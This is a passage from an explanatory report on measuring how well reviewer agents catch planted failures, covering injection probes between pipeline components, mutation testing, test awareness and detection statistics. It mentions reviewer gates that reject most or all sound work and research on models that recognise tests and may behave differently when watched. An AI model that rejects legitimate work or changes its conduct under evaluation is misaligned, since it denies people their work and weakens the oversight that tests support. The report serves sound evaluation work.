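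### Errors that a model writes

Fixed operations, such as raising a number by 40%, are quick to apply but produce errors that look alike. *AEGIS* (Kong, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) instead used a language model to write errors that fit the task. It started with runs in which a team of agents had succeeded and set the agents' randomness as low as possible, so that any later failure would come from the planted error. An injection plan then specified one or more agents and the kinds of error each should make. These kinds came from a list of 14 that other researchers had compiled from over 150 real failures.

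When a named agent's turn came, the error-writing model altered the agent's input or replaced its output. It might write an infinite loop in a programming task or a plausible miscalculation in a mathematics task. If the task then failed, Kong and colleagues kept the run and used the injection plan as its label. This gave them 9,533 labelled failures across six multi-agent frameworks, far more than people had labelled by hand.

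Kong and colleagues built the collection to train models to identify which agent caused a failure. A team testing a gate would have to change the procedure, because the filter discards any run in which the task succeeds, including those where the gate catches the planted error and the worker repairs it. A detection rate based on the remaining runs would leave out many of the gate's successes. To include them, the team would need to keep every run in which the error reached the gate, whatever happened afterwards.

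The labels also need checking, because the model may not write the error that the injection plan specifies. Even if the task fails, a different error may be the cause. In the sales workflow, a model told to plant a miscalculation might instead write an odd but accurate sentence. The tester should recompute the figure from the clean orders before counting the reviewer's approval as a miss.

### Planting at one point and measuring at several

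A fault can disappear or change before it reaches the gate. *A Safety and Security Framework for Real-World Agentic Systems* (Ghosh, Simkin and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to track it. The team, from NVIDIA and the security company Lakera, tested an NVIDIA research assistant that searches documents and the web, summarises what it finds, refines the summary and writes a report.

Ghosh and colleagues planted hostile content, but the difficulty they faced applies to honest errors too. If a tester puts a bad document among the assistant's sources and the report comes out clean, the summariser may have resisted the document, or the search may never have retrieved it. Ghosh and colleagues avoid this ambiguity by treating the workflow as a graph, in which components are nodes and information passes between them along edges. They use an "injection probe" to place the bad content directly on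 the edge between the search and the summariser. Evaluation probes at later nodes then measure whether the content has had its effect.

Each test definition specifies one injection point, any number of evaluation points, the attacker's objective, the measure of success and the expected output. With 22 definitions, 21 attacks for each and five repetitions, the team did 2,310 runs and measured each at three stages, for a total of 6,930 measurements. Help Net Security's *NVIDIA research shows how agentic AI fails under attack* reports that some risks weakened as the text passed through later stages, while others persisted. The automated judge that scored outputs matched human labels in 76.8% of a sample, so small changes between stages may reflect judging errors.

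The tester would not need such a judge for a wrong number in the sales workflow. The tester could alter the result of the worker's query, then check whether the northern total is correct in the table, the draft and the report that goes to the sales director. If the total is wrong in the table but right in the draft, the worker has corrected it and the reviewer agent had nothing to catch. If it is wrong in the draft but right in the final report, the tester can read the reviewer's verdict and reasons to see whether the reviewer caught the error.

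Lakera has since added a version of the method to NVIDIA's open-source toolkit for building agents. The toolkit can measure at several points, but the supplied example has a single agent and measures only the final response. A team that copied those settings for a workflow with review gates would learn whether the planted content affected the final response, but not which gate, if any, stopped it.

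## What makes a planted failure a fair test?

When a reviewer agent approves a report that contains a planted failure, the tester can conclude that the gate missed it only if the planted failure meets five conditions. A tester can easily violate any of them by accident.

The planted failure has to take effect. If the tester deletes the step about duplicates in a week when the database contains no duplicate orders, the report is still correct, and the altered plan is an inactive mutant.

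A planted failure also has to make the work wrong. If the tester reorders the plan so that the worker adds up the east before the north, the change takes effect but the report is the same. Mutation testers use the term "equivalent mutant" for a changed program that behaves like the original on every input, and they leave it out of the score because no test could catch it. A change can also produce work that is different but equally good. For example, the tester might tell the worker to leave out cancelled orders, then find that company policy requires this.

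A planted failure is a fair test only if the gate has access to evidence of it. Suppose the tester changes a price in the orders database. The table, the draft and the log then all show the same wrong revenue. Only the price list would reveal the error, and the reviewer agent never receives it. The reviewer couldn't have caught the error by reading more carefully, though the company may want to give it the price list.

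Each failure has to differ from the others. Suppose 40 of 50 planted failures double-count orders in some region, and the other 10 are all of different kinds. A reviewer agent whose instructions mention duplicates might catch all 40 and miss the rest. Its detection rate would be 80%, although it caught only one of the 11 kinds of failure. Repeating a failure is a good way to measure how much the verdict varies, but the repeats don't count as new failures.

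Finally, nothing should mark the failure as a test. If the tester's prepared tables show whole pounds and the worker's tables show pence, the reviewer agent might send back the prepared ones because of their format but still approve the same error in a table that shows pence.

Breaking the first three conditions makes a gate look worse than it is, because the tester counts correct or unavoidable approvals as misses. A mark usually makes the gate look better, and duplicates can do either. These errors can cancel out, so a test that breaks several conditions can produce a believable figure by luck.

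A gate can also appear to catch a failure that it had no means of detecting. *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (2026) describes a test of reviewers on answers that relied on an outdated clause. Qwen2.5:14b, a small open model, caught 79% of the faults for the right reason when it was given a register of the clauses in force. When it was given only the old clause, nothing in its input showed that the clause was out of date, yet it objected to 40% of the faulty answers. A tester who recorded only verdicts would count those objections as catches.

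### Same fault, same outcome, different evidence

If a reviewer agent receives a fixed set of documents, the tester can check before the run whether they contain evidence of the planted fault. An agent with tools decides what to look up, so the evidence it sees can change from run to run. *SSCBench* (He, Dong and colleagues, 2026) argues that two runs with the same planted fault and the same outcome can therefore mean different things.

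In their example, a customer asks an airline's agent to change a flight. The planted fault blocks the change, but the booking tool still reports success. In one run, the agent tells the customer that the flight has changed and only then reads the reservation, which shows the old flight. In another, the agent reads the reservation first, disregards it, and tells the customer that the flight has changed. Both runs count as failures, but in the first, the agent had no reason to doubt the tool when it told the customer about the change.

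He and colleagues separate such runs by recording when evidence against the fault has fully reached the agent (*T*<sub>E</sub>) and when the agent first uses the affected fact after the fault arrives (*T*<sub>S</sub>). A failure shows that the agent disregarded evidence only if *T*<sub>E</sub> comes before *T*<sub>S</sub>. The evidence must come from a source at least as authoritative as the faulty one, concern the same item in the same state, and be unaffected by the planted fault. It must also be enough to contradict the fault, given what the agent already knows about the task.

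Before adding a case to the benchmark, they also required a record of a run with the fault in place in which the evidence arrived through the ordinary tools and permissions before the first use. They call this record a witness. A run without the fault can't serve as one because it doesn't show that the evidence would contradict the fault.

SSCBench has 120 cases on τ-bench's retail and airline tasks, 30 for each of four faults. The faults move a return flight to an earlier date, change the type of payment, swap an option on an ordered item, or block an update while reporting success. Five model configurations attempted the cases, but only on tasks they had already solved without a fault, for a total of 1,191 runs. The fault took effect in 1,189 of them.

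In the main analysis of blocked updates, agents relied on the false success message in 101 of 141 runs. The timing of the evidence in those 101 runs was as follows:

| When the agent saw the unchanged reservation | Runs |
|---|---|
| Before it first relied on the success message | 17 |
| Afterwards | 27 |
| Never | 57 |

The 72% failure rate fairly measures how often the fault spread, but only 17 of the 101 failures show an agent ignoring evidence it had.

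The models also differed greatly in what they looked up. GPT-5.6 Luna saw the reservation in time in all 29 of its runs, GPT-5.6 Terra in 2 of 25 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro in none of 30. Terra and DeepSeek failed every time, but they so rarely saw the reservation in time that their failures show almost nothing about how they treat contrary evidence. Their failure to check in time may matter just as much to an airline.

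A small feature of the setup could affect what the agents saw. When He and colleagues removed a cue to read the reservation back, the evidence arrived in time in none of 115 runs, down from 54, and failures rose from 76 to 115. By contrast, when the fault moved the return flight, the same tool result still showed the outbound flight, so the evidence was there in time in all 149 runs. The agent still relied on the wrong date in every run.

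These agents handled customer service, but a reviewer agent that can query the orders database raises the same problem. The tester should record whether the reviewer opened the relevant orders before giving its verdict. This is hard to automate. He and colleagues compared automated methods with human reviewers, and the best automated method found the exact step where an agent first relied on the fault in only 51% of cases.

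### How hardware researchers qualify mutants

Chip designers can be stricter about their planted failures, because software can prove whether two circuits behave identically. *Trust, but Validate the Instrument* (Xiao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) examines how well tests planned by AI models catch security flaws in chip designs. The researchers made four faulty versions, or mutants, of each of 31 designs, for example by leaving out an authorisation check or weakening a reset. All 124 mutants had to pass seven checks before any AI-planned test ran. Most of these checks have a rough counterpart in an agentic workflow.

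| Check on the hardware mutant | What it rules out | Counterpart in the sales workflow |
|---|---|---|
| The code compiles | Copies that fail for a trivial reason | The faulty report opens normally |
| The external interface matches the original's | Copies that look different from outside | The report has the usual columns and format |
| Software can turn both versions into circuits | Code that could never become a chip | The worker could have produced such a report |
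| A witness, here a permitted input, exposes the difference at the outputs | Faults that no test could reach or observe | A specific line in the log contradicts the report |
| A formal proof shows that the mutant is not equivalent | Changes that make no difference | The northern total, recalculated from clean orders, differs from the reported one |
| The witness still works in the actual test setup | Faults that disappear in the real test | The error is in the exact files that the reviewer agent received |
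| A formal proof shows that the four mutants differ from one another | Duplicates | No two planted failures have the same effect |

A mutant that passes these checks can be caught by a fair test, but the checks don't measure how hard it is to catch. To gauge the difficulty, Xiao and colleagues generated tests with a simple program that used no AI. It caught 36 of the 124 mutants with tests of 32 steps, 75 with 64 steps and 78 with 128, so the mutants were neither trivial nor impossible to catch.

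The main experiment then failed for a reason unrelated to the mutants. Xiao and colleagues sent 1,860 requests to AI models. The provider's system accepted 1,857 of the responses as correctly formatted, but only nine met the rules of the system meant to run them. The instructions to the models had left out one of those rules, about resetting the circuit, and even the team's own sample response broke it. If the team had counted every invalid response as four missed mutants, the models would have scored close to zero because of a fault in the test setup. The team instead published the incident and drew no conclusion about the models.

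A workflow can fail in the same way if the software that reads the reviewer agent's verdicts treats any it can't parse as approvals. The tester would then blame the reviewer for missing errors it had caught. The tester could expose this problem before the main test by sending through one error too obvious to miss, such as a negative sales total, and checking that the workflow stops the report.

### Activation probes

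Nobody can prove two prompts are equivalent, so a tester who changes an agent's instructions has to run the agent to find out whether the change affected its behavior. *Test-Driven AI Agent Definition (TDAD)* (Rehan, 2026) includes this step in a method for developing agents.

In Rehan's method, one coding agent turns a written specification into tests, and a second revises the prompt of the agent being built until it passes them. A third then writes faulty versions of the finished prompt to check whether the tests detect the faults. It works from a list of intended faults, such as letting a customer change an account without an identity check, and it never sees the tests.

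Each faulty prompt must first pass an activation probe, a test case designed to trigger the intended fault. For the missing identity check, a probe could ask for an account change and then use the tool-call record to see whether the check took place. If the fault hasn't appeared after five attempts, Rehan excludes the faulty prompt from the score. Finding the fault with the probe never counts as a catch, because the probe's author knew what to look for.

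In four agents built for jobs such as customer support and expense approval, 87% of the intended mutations took effect. On average, the tests caught between 86% and 100% of these, depending on the agent and the version of its specification. Two surviving mutants showed the developers what their tests didn't cover. One made a data analysis agent invent figures, and the other made an incident response agent skip its runbook, the manual of set procedures.

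A mutation may fail to take effect because the finished prompt resists it, which is a good reason to exclude it from the score. But Rehan acknowledges that some excluded mutants may reflect real blind spots, in which case the score is too high. If a team tries to plant 100 faults, 87 take effect, and the tests catch all 87, the score is 100%. If the other 13 were real faults that the tests would have missed, the score should be 87%. Readers can work out this range if the team publishes the number of exclusions.

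### Realistic errors

A planted failure can meet all five conditions and still be unlike the errors agents make. The quickest way to plant one is to change a single token, such as a number or a comparison sign, but this leaves everything around it intact. If the tester changes one figure in a sales report, the commentary still describes the old figure. A worker that misunderstands the request will repeat the misunderstanding in the table, comparison and commentary, so the reviewer agent has fewer contradictions to find. On RTLReviewBench, a benchmark of hardware code review, reviewers missed 28 of 504 real bugs but only 9 of 504 mutants on the same designs.

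Planted failures can also be so easy that every gate catches them. In *On the LLM Verification for Argument Graph Generation* (2026), a model reviewed small diagrams of arguments and caught nearly all the planted defects, so detection rates could not distinguish it from the study's other checker. The correct diagrams were more informative, since the model objected to 11 of 112.

The mix of planted failures matters too. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) cites a study by Chen and colleagues in which models caught wrongly inserted items six to seven times as often as missing ones. Chen and colleagues argue that a reviewer can question only the items it can name, so it must think of a missing item before it can notice the omission. If the worker usually leaves things out, a tester who mostly inserts wrong items would therefore overestimate how often the gate catches the worker's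 mistakes.

Expert-validated flaws are a slower alternative. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *FindTheFlaws*, built five collections of long solutions with known errors, in medicine, mathematics, science, programming and other fields, and used a different method for each:

- For medicine, they planted nothing. They collected GPT-4's own answers to 319 exam questions, 80% of them wrong according to the answer key, and two clinicians evaluated each answer.
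- For a collection on law, surgery and the constructed language Lojban, at least two experts read every sentence of 452 arguments that models had written. In law, a sentence counted as flawed if at least two of three experts objected. In the other subjects, both experts had to object.
- For graduate-level science, GPT-4 drafted flawed solutions, and experts, most of them with doctorates, rewrote many of the drafts so that the errors would fool a non-expert.
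- For programming, GPT-4 added a subtle bug to working code. Recchia and colleagues kept the result only if the code then failed its original tests, and they selected bugs that GPT-4 itself had failed to spot.
- For mathematics and related subjects, GPT-4 planted an error in an expert's solution, and the researchers checked each one by hand. In four of the 95 solutions that remained, the final answer was still correct by coincidence.

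The clinicians reported spending a median of 29 minutes per question. Their work also showed how hard it can be to establish that something is wrong. On 97 of the 319 medical questions, neither clinician chose the official answer, and Recchia and colleagues left those questions out of their results. A tester can recalculate a sales total, but in medicine or law the tester may have to settle a disagreement among experts before blaming a gate.

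Recchia and colleagues accept that planted flaws are always somewhat artificial, and that models trying to deceive a reviewer might make different errors. Even the natural errors are out of date, because they come from models released in 2023 and early 2024. A company would probably learn more by taking mistakes its own worker made last month and planting them in this month's reports.

### How often to plant failures

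People miss a larger share of errors when errors are rare. In normal use, perhaps one report in a hundred is bad, so a test that makes half of the work bad can produce a detection rate that is precise but too high. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* describes a study in which Wolfe and colleagues asked people to search images for a target. People missed 7% of targets when half of the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. Trained radiologists and airport security officers also show this low-prevalence effect, according to *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*.

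*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people needed much more evidence before they reported one, but their ability to tell a target from a distractor did not reliably change. Under the usual statistical model, for instance, a reviewer who catches 84% of bad reports and rejects 16% of sound ones has the same ability as one who catches 50% and rejects 2%, but the second needs more evidence before rejecting a report. A test with many planted failures would therefore tend to overstate both how many errors a human approver catches in normal use and how much sound work the approver rejects.

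Caruso and colleagues found signs of publication bias, so the true shift may be smaller than their average. They also found a larger shift when people learned after each image whether they had been right. That could matter to a company that tells its approvers the result of every test.

Planted failures can also improve the performance they are supposed to measure. Airport scanners in many countries add images of fake weapons to the scans of real bags and tell the officer afterwards. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, tested a similar idea on students searching for a letter T among Ls. A T appeared in 10% of ordinary trials. When the researchers mixed 50 extra trials containing a T into 250 ordinary ones and gave feedback on the extra trials, the students found more Ts in the ordinary trials, with no significant rise in false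 alarms. In a second experiment, the students searched for two different letters, and the improvement depended on how often each letter had appeared in the extra trials. If this carries over to sales reports, planting double-counted orders would help an approver notice double counting but do little to help them notice out-of-date orders.

Other results are less encouraging. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* notes that bursts of frequent targets increased false alarms as well as detection in an earlier experiment. In *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, screeners did not find more cancers when known cases were inserted than when two people screened each image.

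Expectations can also affect experts who review the work of AI models. During the medical part of FindTheFlaws, Recchia and colleagues told the clinicians that the model got only 20% of such questions right. One clinician's rate of agreement with the model then fell from 69% to 58%, while the other clinicians' rate hardly changed. The questions before and after the announcement were different, so this is weak evidence. In interviews for *Same Scrutiny, More Time* (2026), programmers who trusted AI less said they looked harder for logical errors in code labelled as AI-written, while those who trusted it more said they expected problems of quality and consistency.

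All of this evidence comes from people. The rate of planting shouldn't affect a reviewer agent that starts each review with no memory of earlier ones, because it has no information about how common bad reports are. If the agent reviews many reports in one conversation or keeps notes between reviews, the rate could affect it. A tester can check this by planting the same failures at two rates and comparing the results.

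### Models that recognise a test

A reviewer agent with no memory might still recognise a single planted failure as a test. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) summarises research showing that models can often tell when they are being tested, and that larger models are better at it. *EvalDetectBench* (2026) measures this ability in frontier models. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes an outside evaluator that declined to assess a frontier model's alignment. The evaluator considered its own results unreliable because the model had so often mentioned that it might be in a test.

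It is less clear how much recognition changes behaviour. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* summarises an experiment by Hua and colleagues, who trained a model to behave differently when it recognised a test. It also cites Knecht and colleagues, who found that reasoning models behaved much the same whether or not they said they were in a test. This research is mostly about models' own behaviour rather than how they judge another agent's work. A reviewer agent that suspected a test might read more carefully, or it might approve a bad report because nothing seemed to be at stake.

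The tester can at least remove the obvious clues, such as a file name that contains the word "test". It also helps to prepare the control cases with the same script, file format and interceptor as the planted failures. Any mark the process leaves will then appear on sound reports too, so a reviewer agent that rejects work because of the mark will reject sound and bad reports alike.

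## How is a gate scored?

In the sales workflow, the tester finishes with four counts: bad reports rejected, bad reports approved, sound reports rejected and sound reports approved. From these, the tester calculates the false acceptance rate (the share of bad reports approved) and the false rejection rate (the share of sound reports rejected). In the formulas below, *d* is the detection rate (one minus the false acceptance rate) and *f* is the false rejection rate.

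Either rate on its own can make a useless gate look perfect.

| Gate | False acceptance rate | False rejection rate | *d* − *f* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rejects everything | 0% | 100% | 0 |
| Approves everything | 100% | 0% | 0 |
| Rejects half of all reports at random | 50% | 50% | 0 |
| Catches 90% of bad reports, rejects 20% of sound ones | 10% | 20% | 70 points |

*Bounded Loops* (2026), a paper on agents that retry a task until a gate approves it, argues that a gate that approves everything is worse than one that rejects everything, because it certifies broken work as complete. *VerifierBench* (2026) tests programs that language models write to check agents' work, and found that programs that rejected every test case they received produced 88% to 96% of each model's false rejections. A moderate average false-rejection rate can therefore come from a few gates that reject everything while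 the rest work well.

The last column, *d* − *f*, is zero for any gate whose decisions don't depend on the report, so it is a useful first check. It can't replace the two rates, because a company might strongly prefer one of two gates with the same score. For example, a gate that catches 72% of bad reports and rejects 2% of sound ones also scores 70 points.

The counts also have to include every item. In an early round of tests, the gates in *Bounded Loops* reported that they could not run on 84 of 233 altered items. Those items were left out of the count, and the false acceptance rate on the rest looked perfect. The gates should have rejected the empty or malformed work. Before the run, a tester should finalize the list of bad items and decide how to count timeouts and missing verdicts. If the tester discards planted failures as harmless because the gate approved them, the false acceptance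 rate will be zero however poor the gate is.

### How much approved work is still bad

Suppose a share *p* of the reports that reach the gate are bad. The gate approves a share 1 − *d* of those, so bad approved reports make up *p*(1 − *d*) of all reports. Sound approved reports make up (1 − *p*)(1 − *f*). The share of approved reports that are bad is therefore

*p*(1 − *d*) / [*p*(1 − *d*) + (1 − *p*)(1 − *f*)].

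Similarly, the share of rejections that are mistaken is (1 − *p*)*f* / [(1 − *p*)*f* + *pd*]. The table applies both formulas to 1,000 reports and a gate with *d* = 0.90 and *f* = 0.20.

| | *p* = 0.10 | *p* = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| Bad reports: rejected / approved | 90 / 10 | 9 / 1 |
| Sound reports: rejected / approved | 180 / 720 | 198 / 792 |
| Share of approved reports that are bad | 10 of 730, or 1.4% | 1 of 793, or 0.13% |
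| Share of rejections that are mistaken | 180 of 270, or 67% | 198 of 207, or 96% |

The gate is identical in both columns. With the better worker, in the second column, approved reports are about ten times less likely to be bad, but only one rejection in 23 is for a real error, compared with one in three in the first column.

The tester can't take these shares directly from the test results. If half of the test reports are bad, 11% of the approved ones will be bad, but that figure doesn't apply to normal use. The tester can get *d* and *f* from the test but needs another source for *p*.

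One way to estimate *p* is to work backwards from *R*, the share of ordinary reports that the gate rejects. *R* equals *pd* + (1 − *p*)*f*, so *p* = (*R* − *f*) / (*d* − *f*). If the reviewer rejects 27% of ordinary reports, *p* is (0.27 − 0.20) / (0.90 − 0.20), or 0.10. Rogan and Gladen published an equivalent correction in 1978, and *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies it to models that grade other models' answers.

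The method needs accurate values of *d* and *f*, especially when bad work is rare. With *p* = 0.01, the gate rejects 20.7% of reports. If the tester had measured *f* as 22% instead of 20%, the estimate of *p* would be negative. In one example from Lee and colleagues, an interval less than ten percentage points wide requires about 200 human-labelled answers, even with unlimited unlabelled answers. The detection rate measured on planted failures must also hold for the worker's own errors. If the planted failures were too easy to catch, the measured *d* would be too high and the estimate of *p* too low.

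### Credit for the right reason

A rejection should count as a detection only if the reviewer names the planted failure as a reason, because a worker usually repairs only what the reviewer complains about. A reviewer that wrongly rejects 20% of good reports might also reject about 20% of bad ones without noticing the planted failure.

*From Prose to Properties* (2026), which tests automated checks on research claims, scores whether a check found the fault separately from whether its verdict was correct. The two can differ a lot. In *RTLReviewBench*, Mahmud (2026) found that Llama 3.3 rejected 74% of faulty hardware modules but correctly explained the fault in only 41%.

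The reasons a strict reviewer gives for its rejections can also count in its favour. In *A semi-autonomous multi-agent pipeline for high-energy astrophysics research with enforced provenance*, the co-lead rejected 46 of the 47 planted defects that got past the automatic checks, but also 40 of 69 correct changes. Rejecting 40 of every 69 changes at random would have stopped about 27 of the 47 defects, so the number of rejections alone doesn't show how many defects the co-lead found.

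Someone has to judge whether a reason names the failure, and the tester should write a rule for this before reading any verdicts. For the double counting, "the northern total includes repeated orders" clearly qualifies, while "please check the figures" doesn't. "The northern total looks high" is borderline, so the rule should cover it.

In larger tests, language models often do this matching. Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, planted 357 errors in 30 recent preprints and asked AI reviewers for referee reports. Three models from different companies compared each report with the record of planted errors and decided by majority vote whether the reviewer had found the error. Uncertain cases went to another model call that included the whole paper. All three models agreed on 93.5% of 4,084 decisions, but they may sometimes have agreed because they made the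 same mistake. Zubeldia and colleagues compared the results with a human's on only one paper.

Mahmud found that his two main judges each rated explanations from their own company's models more favourably, by up to 9 percentage points. He used a third company's model to settle disagreements, and a person checked all 50 explanations that the judges had labelled as false claims and confirmed 48 of them.

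### Flags on clean runs

A reviewer can also name the planted failure because it gives the same warning whether or not the failure is present. Suppose it writes "possible duplicates in the north" on 80% of reports with planted double counting and on 30% of reports from clean runs. The double counting raised the rate by only 50 percentage points. The tester should subtract the rate on clean runs from the detection rate or publish the two together. Publishing both is better, because 80% and 30% give the same difference as 52% and 2%.

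The tester needs to count how often a specific complaint, such as one about duplicates, appears in the control cases, whatever the verdict. This rate differs from the false rejection rate because the reviewer may mention duplicates and still approve the report, or reject a sound report over something else.

*Evidence-First Agentic Verification* uses 637 pairs of faulty and clean records. Its main score is the detection rate on the faulty records minus the false alarm rate on the clean ones. Both records in a pair come from the same run, so a verifier that flags something unusual about the run will probably flag both, which adds nothing to its score.

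Objections to clean runs need checking before they count as false alarms, since work with no planted failure may still contain real errors. Zubeldia and colleagues used preprints with nothing planted in them as controls, and had each clear objection to one checked, with code or algebra software for numbers and equations and with models for the rest. Likewise, if a reviewer agent flags double counting in a supposedly sound sales report, the tester should first recalculate the total from the orders.

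### How much a few dozen trials can show

A gate that catches 45 of 50 planted failures has a measured detection rate of 90%, but another 50 failures of the same kinds might give a different figure. The 95% exact binomial (Clopper–Pearson) interval, which is the range of true rates reasonably compatible with this result, runs from 78% to 97%. If *p* = 0.10 and *f* = 0.20 are known, the share of approved reports that are bad could be anywhere from about 0.5% to 2.9%.

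A run with no misses is easy to overrate. A gate that misses 5% of failures has a probability of 0.95<sup>60</sup>, or 4.6%, of getting through 60 independent trials without a miss. Zero misses in 60 therefore rules out miss rates above about 5%, but not much below that. In general, the upper limit after *n* trials without a miss is 1 − 0.05<sup>1/*n*</sup>, which is roughly 3/*n*. (This is a one-sided 95% limit. The two-sided interval, which papers quote more often, reaches 6.0% for 60 trials.)

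The same arithmetic applies to control cases. The checks in *From Prose to Properties* raised no false alarms on 19 valid controls, but the two-sided interval extends to a false rejection rate of nearly 18%. *Bounded Loops* reports no false acceptances among 171 mechanically planted failures and none among 38 that AI agents wrote, with upper limits of 2.2% and 9.2%. Both results came after the developers had used the same collection to find and repair faults in the gates, so the limits may be too low for failures the developers haven't seen.

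All of these limits assume that the trials are independent, which they aren't if the same failure is submitted repeatedly. Mahmud asked three models for five verdicts on each module, and all five agreed on 93% to 94% of the modules. Suppose a tester runs 60 trials by submitting 12 failures five times each. If the repeats always agree, the 60 trials give no more information than 12 would, and the upper limit on the miss rate after zero misses is about 22%.

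More generally, *n* trials that run each item *k* times give about as much information as *n* / [1 + (*k* − 1)*ρ*] independent trials, where *ρ* is the correlation between verdicts on the same item. With *ρ* = 0.9, the 60 trials give about as much information as 13 independent ones.

A workflow may also submit the same work to a gate several times in normal use, because rejected work is resubmitted. The astrophysics pipeline allows five submissions by default. If a gate has a 90% detection rate and its verdicts are independent, a bad report submitted five times without being fixed has a 1 − 0.9<sup>5</sup>, or 41%, chance of being approved at least once. If the gate always gives the same verdict on the same report, the chance stays at 10%. The tester should therefore record both the first verdict and the final outcome after all permitted submissions. Whether the worker fixes the fault between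 submissions is a separate measurement.

Different failures can be correlated too. An unusually clear log makes every error in that week's report easier to find. Zubeldia and colleagues planted up to 12 errors in each paper, so they calculated their intervals with a paper-level bootstrap. They drew papers at random, with replacement, until they had as many as in the original set, recalculated the detection rate, and repeated this 2,000 times. Each drawn paper kept all its errors, so the spread of the results reflected differences between papers. A tester who plants five errors in each of 12 weekly reports could resample the weeks in the same way. Reports of such intervals should state which source of variation they cover, as *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) recommends, because uncertainty about new reports differs from uncertainty about repeated verdicts on old ones.

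A team that has set a minimum detection rate needs a rule for unclear results. *AgentAssay* (Bhardwaj, 2026) gives tests of agents three possible verdicts: pass if the whole confidence interval is above the required rate, fail if it is all below, and inconclusive otherwise. With a required rate of 85% and an observed rate of 90%, the result is inconclusive after 50 or 100 trials but a pass after 200.

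The team shouldn't keep adding trials until the ordinary interval meets the threshold, because each check is another chance to stop on a lucky result. Intervals that stay valid however often the team checks are much wider. For one set of results in *Bounded Loops*, the upper limit on the false acceptance rate was 6.6% with a fixed number of trials and 19.2% with continuous checking.

### Comparing two gates

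Two gates should judge the same items, so that neither gets an easier set. *Self-Healing Agentic Orchestrators for Reliable Tool-Augmented Large Language Model Systems* (2026), for example, shares one set of random seeds for its planted faults across all the methods it compares. The tester can then look at each item separately. Suppose gates A and B both review 50 reports with planted failures:

| | B catches it | B misses it |
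|---|---|---|
| **A catches it** | 38 | 8 |
| **A misses it** | 1 | 3 |

Gate A catches 46 of the 50 failures and gate B catches 39. The 41 reports on which they agree don't help to separate them. Of the nine on which they disagree, eight favour gate A and one favours gate B. If the gates were equally good, each disagreement would be as likely to favour one as the other, like a coin toss, and a split at least this uneven would happen with probability 20/512, or 3.9%. This is the exact McNemar test. Comparing 46 of 50 with 39 of 50 without pairing the results would give about 9%, so pairing gets more information out of the same failures. The tester should run the same comparison on the control cases, because gate A may catch more failures only because it rejects more reports of every kind.

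Pairing can also show a significant difference between two reviewers whose intervals overlap. On the astrophysics papers, the reviewing system that Zubeldia and colleagues built found 70.6% of planted errors (±6.2 points), and a single GPT-5.5 reviewer found 61.3% (±6.6). The paired bootstrap showed a significant difference because much of the uncertainty in each rate came from which papers were in the set, and that affected both reviewers.

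Testing many kinds of failure separately also makes a false result more likely. If two equally good gates go through 13 independent comparisons, each with a 5% chance of wrongly finding a difference, the chance of at least one false result is nearly half. Both Mahmud and Bhardwaj use the Holm–Bonferroni correction for this. It requires the smallest of the 13 p-values to be below 5%/13, the next below 5%/12, and so on, stopping at the first that misses its threshold.

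### Choosing between gates by cost

Often one gate misses less and the other rejects less sound work, so the choice depends on what each error costs. If a missed defect costs *C*<sub>M</sub> and a false rejection costs *C*<sub>F</sub>, the expected cost of a gate's errors per report is

*p*(1 − *d*)*C*<sub>M</sub> + (1 − *p*)*fC*<sub>F</sub>.

Suppose a wrong sales report costs the company £1,000 and a false rejection costs £20 of somebody's time. For the two reviewers, the example borrows the error rates of two models that Mahmud tested on hardware code. The strict one, Gemini 3.8 Flash, missed none of 114 faulty modules but rejected 13.2% of correct ones. The lenient one, Claude Haiku 5.5, missed 3.5% and rejected 1.8%. Their costs per 1,000 reports would be as follows:

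| Share of bad reports | Strict reviewer | Lenient reviewer | Approving everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | £2,376 | £3,824 | £100,000 |
| 1% | £2,614 | £706 | £10,000 |

The strict reviewer is cheaper when one report in ten is bad, but the lenient reviewer is cheaper when only one in a hundred is. The strict reviewer costs less whenever the ratio of the cost of a missed defect to the cost of a false rejection, *C*<sub>M</sub>/*C*<sub>F</sub>, is greater than (1 − *p*)/*p* times the difference in false rejection rates divided by the difference in detection rates. That threshold is about 29 at *p* = 0.10 and about 322 at *p* = 0.01, while the cost ratio in the example is 50. A company that isn't sure of its costs can calculate the threshold first and then judge only whether its cost ratio is clearly above or below it.

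The company should also check whether the difference between the reviewers could be due to chance. Zero misses in 114 is compatible with a miss rate of up to 3.2%. At that rate, the strict reviewer would cost £5,576 in the first row, more than the lenient one. A paired test on the misses, four against none, gives a p-value of 0.125, so the strict reviewer's advantage could easily be due to chance. Its extra false rejections, 15 against 2, are very unlikely to be due to chance. The company should plant more failures before accepting the cost of those rejections.

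Assigning the same cost to every miss is also a simplification. A report that mistakenly doubles the northern orders could lead the sales director to hire staff, while a rounding error would probably change nothing. The company can grade failures by severity, as Zubeldia and colleagues did with three levels, then measure a detection rate and set a cost for each level. The cost of a false rejection may also change. Once most rejections turn out to be mistaken, staff may start approving rejected reports without reading the reasons, and the company will then pay for some of the errors the gate did catch.

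## How well do reviewer agents tell bad work from good?

The two most detailed tests of reviewer agents both involve code. In both, some reviewers that approved almost no bad work also rejected more than half of the sound work. (The idea of testing model reviewers this way is a few years old. In 2024, OpenAI trained models it called critics to find bugs in code, including bugs that people had inserted.)

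### Planted defects in an astrophysics pipeline

The astrophysics pipeline from earlier sections analyses data from an X-ray satellite. When its agents need an analysis tool that doesn't exist, a coding agent writes one from a brief, and later analyses reuse it. A faulty tool could spoil many results, so each new tool has to pass two gates. Zhou (2026) tested both gates in *A semi-autonomous multi-agent pipeline for high-energy astrophysics research*.

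The first gate applies seven automatic checks:

1. The tool's tests have the same outcome when the gate runs them twice.
2. The tests pass.
3. The text contains none of 35 phrases that often accompany invented results, such as "dummy data".
4. The code contains no placeholder functions and adds no binary data.
5. The files are valid Python.
6. The tool comes with a description and a test file, and the changes stay within permitted folders.
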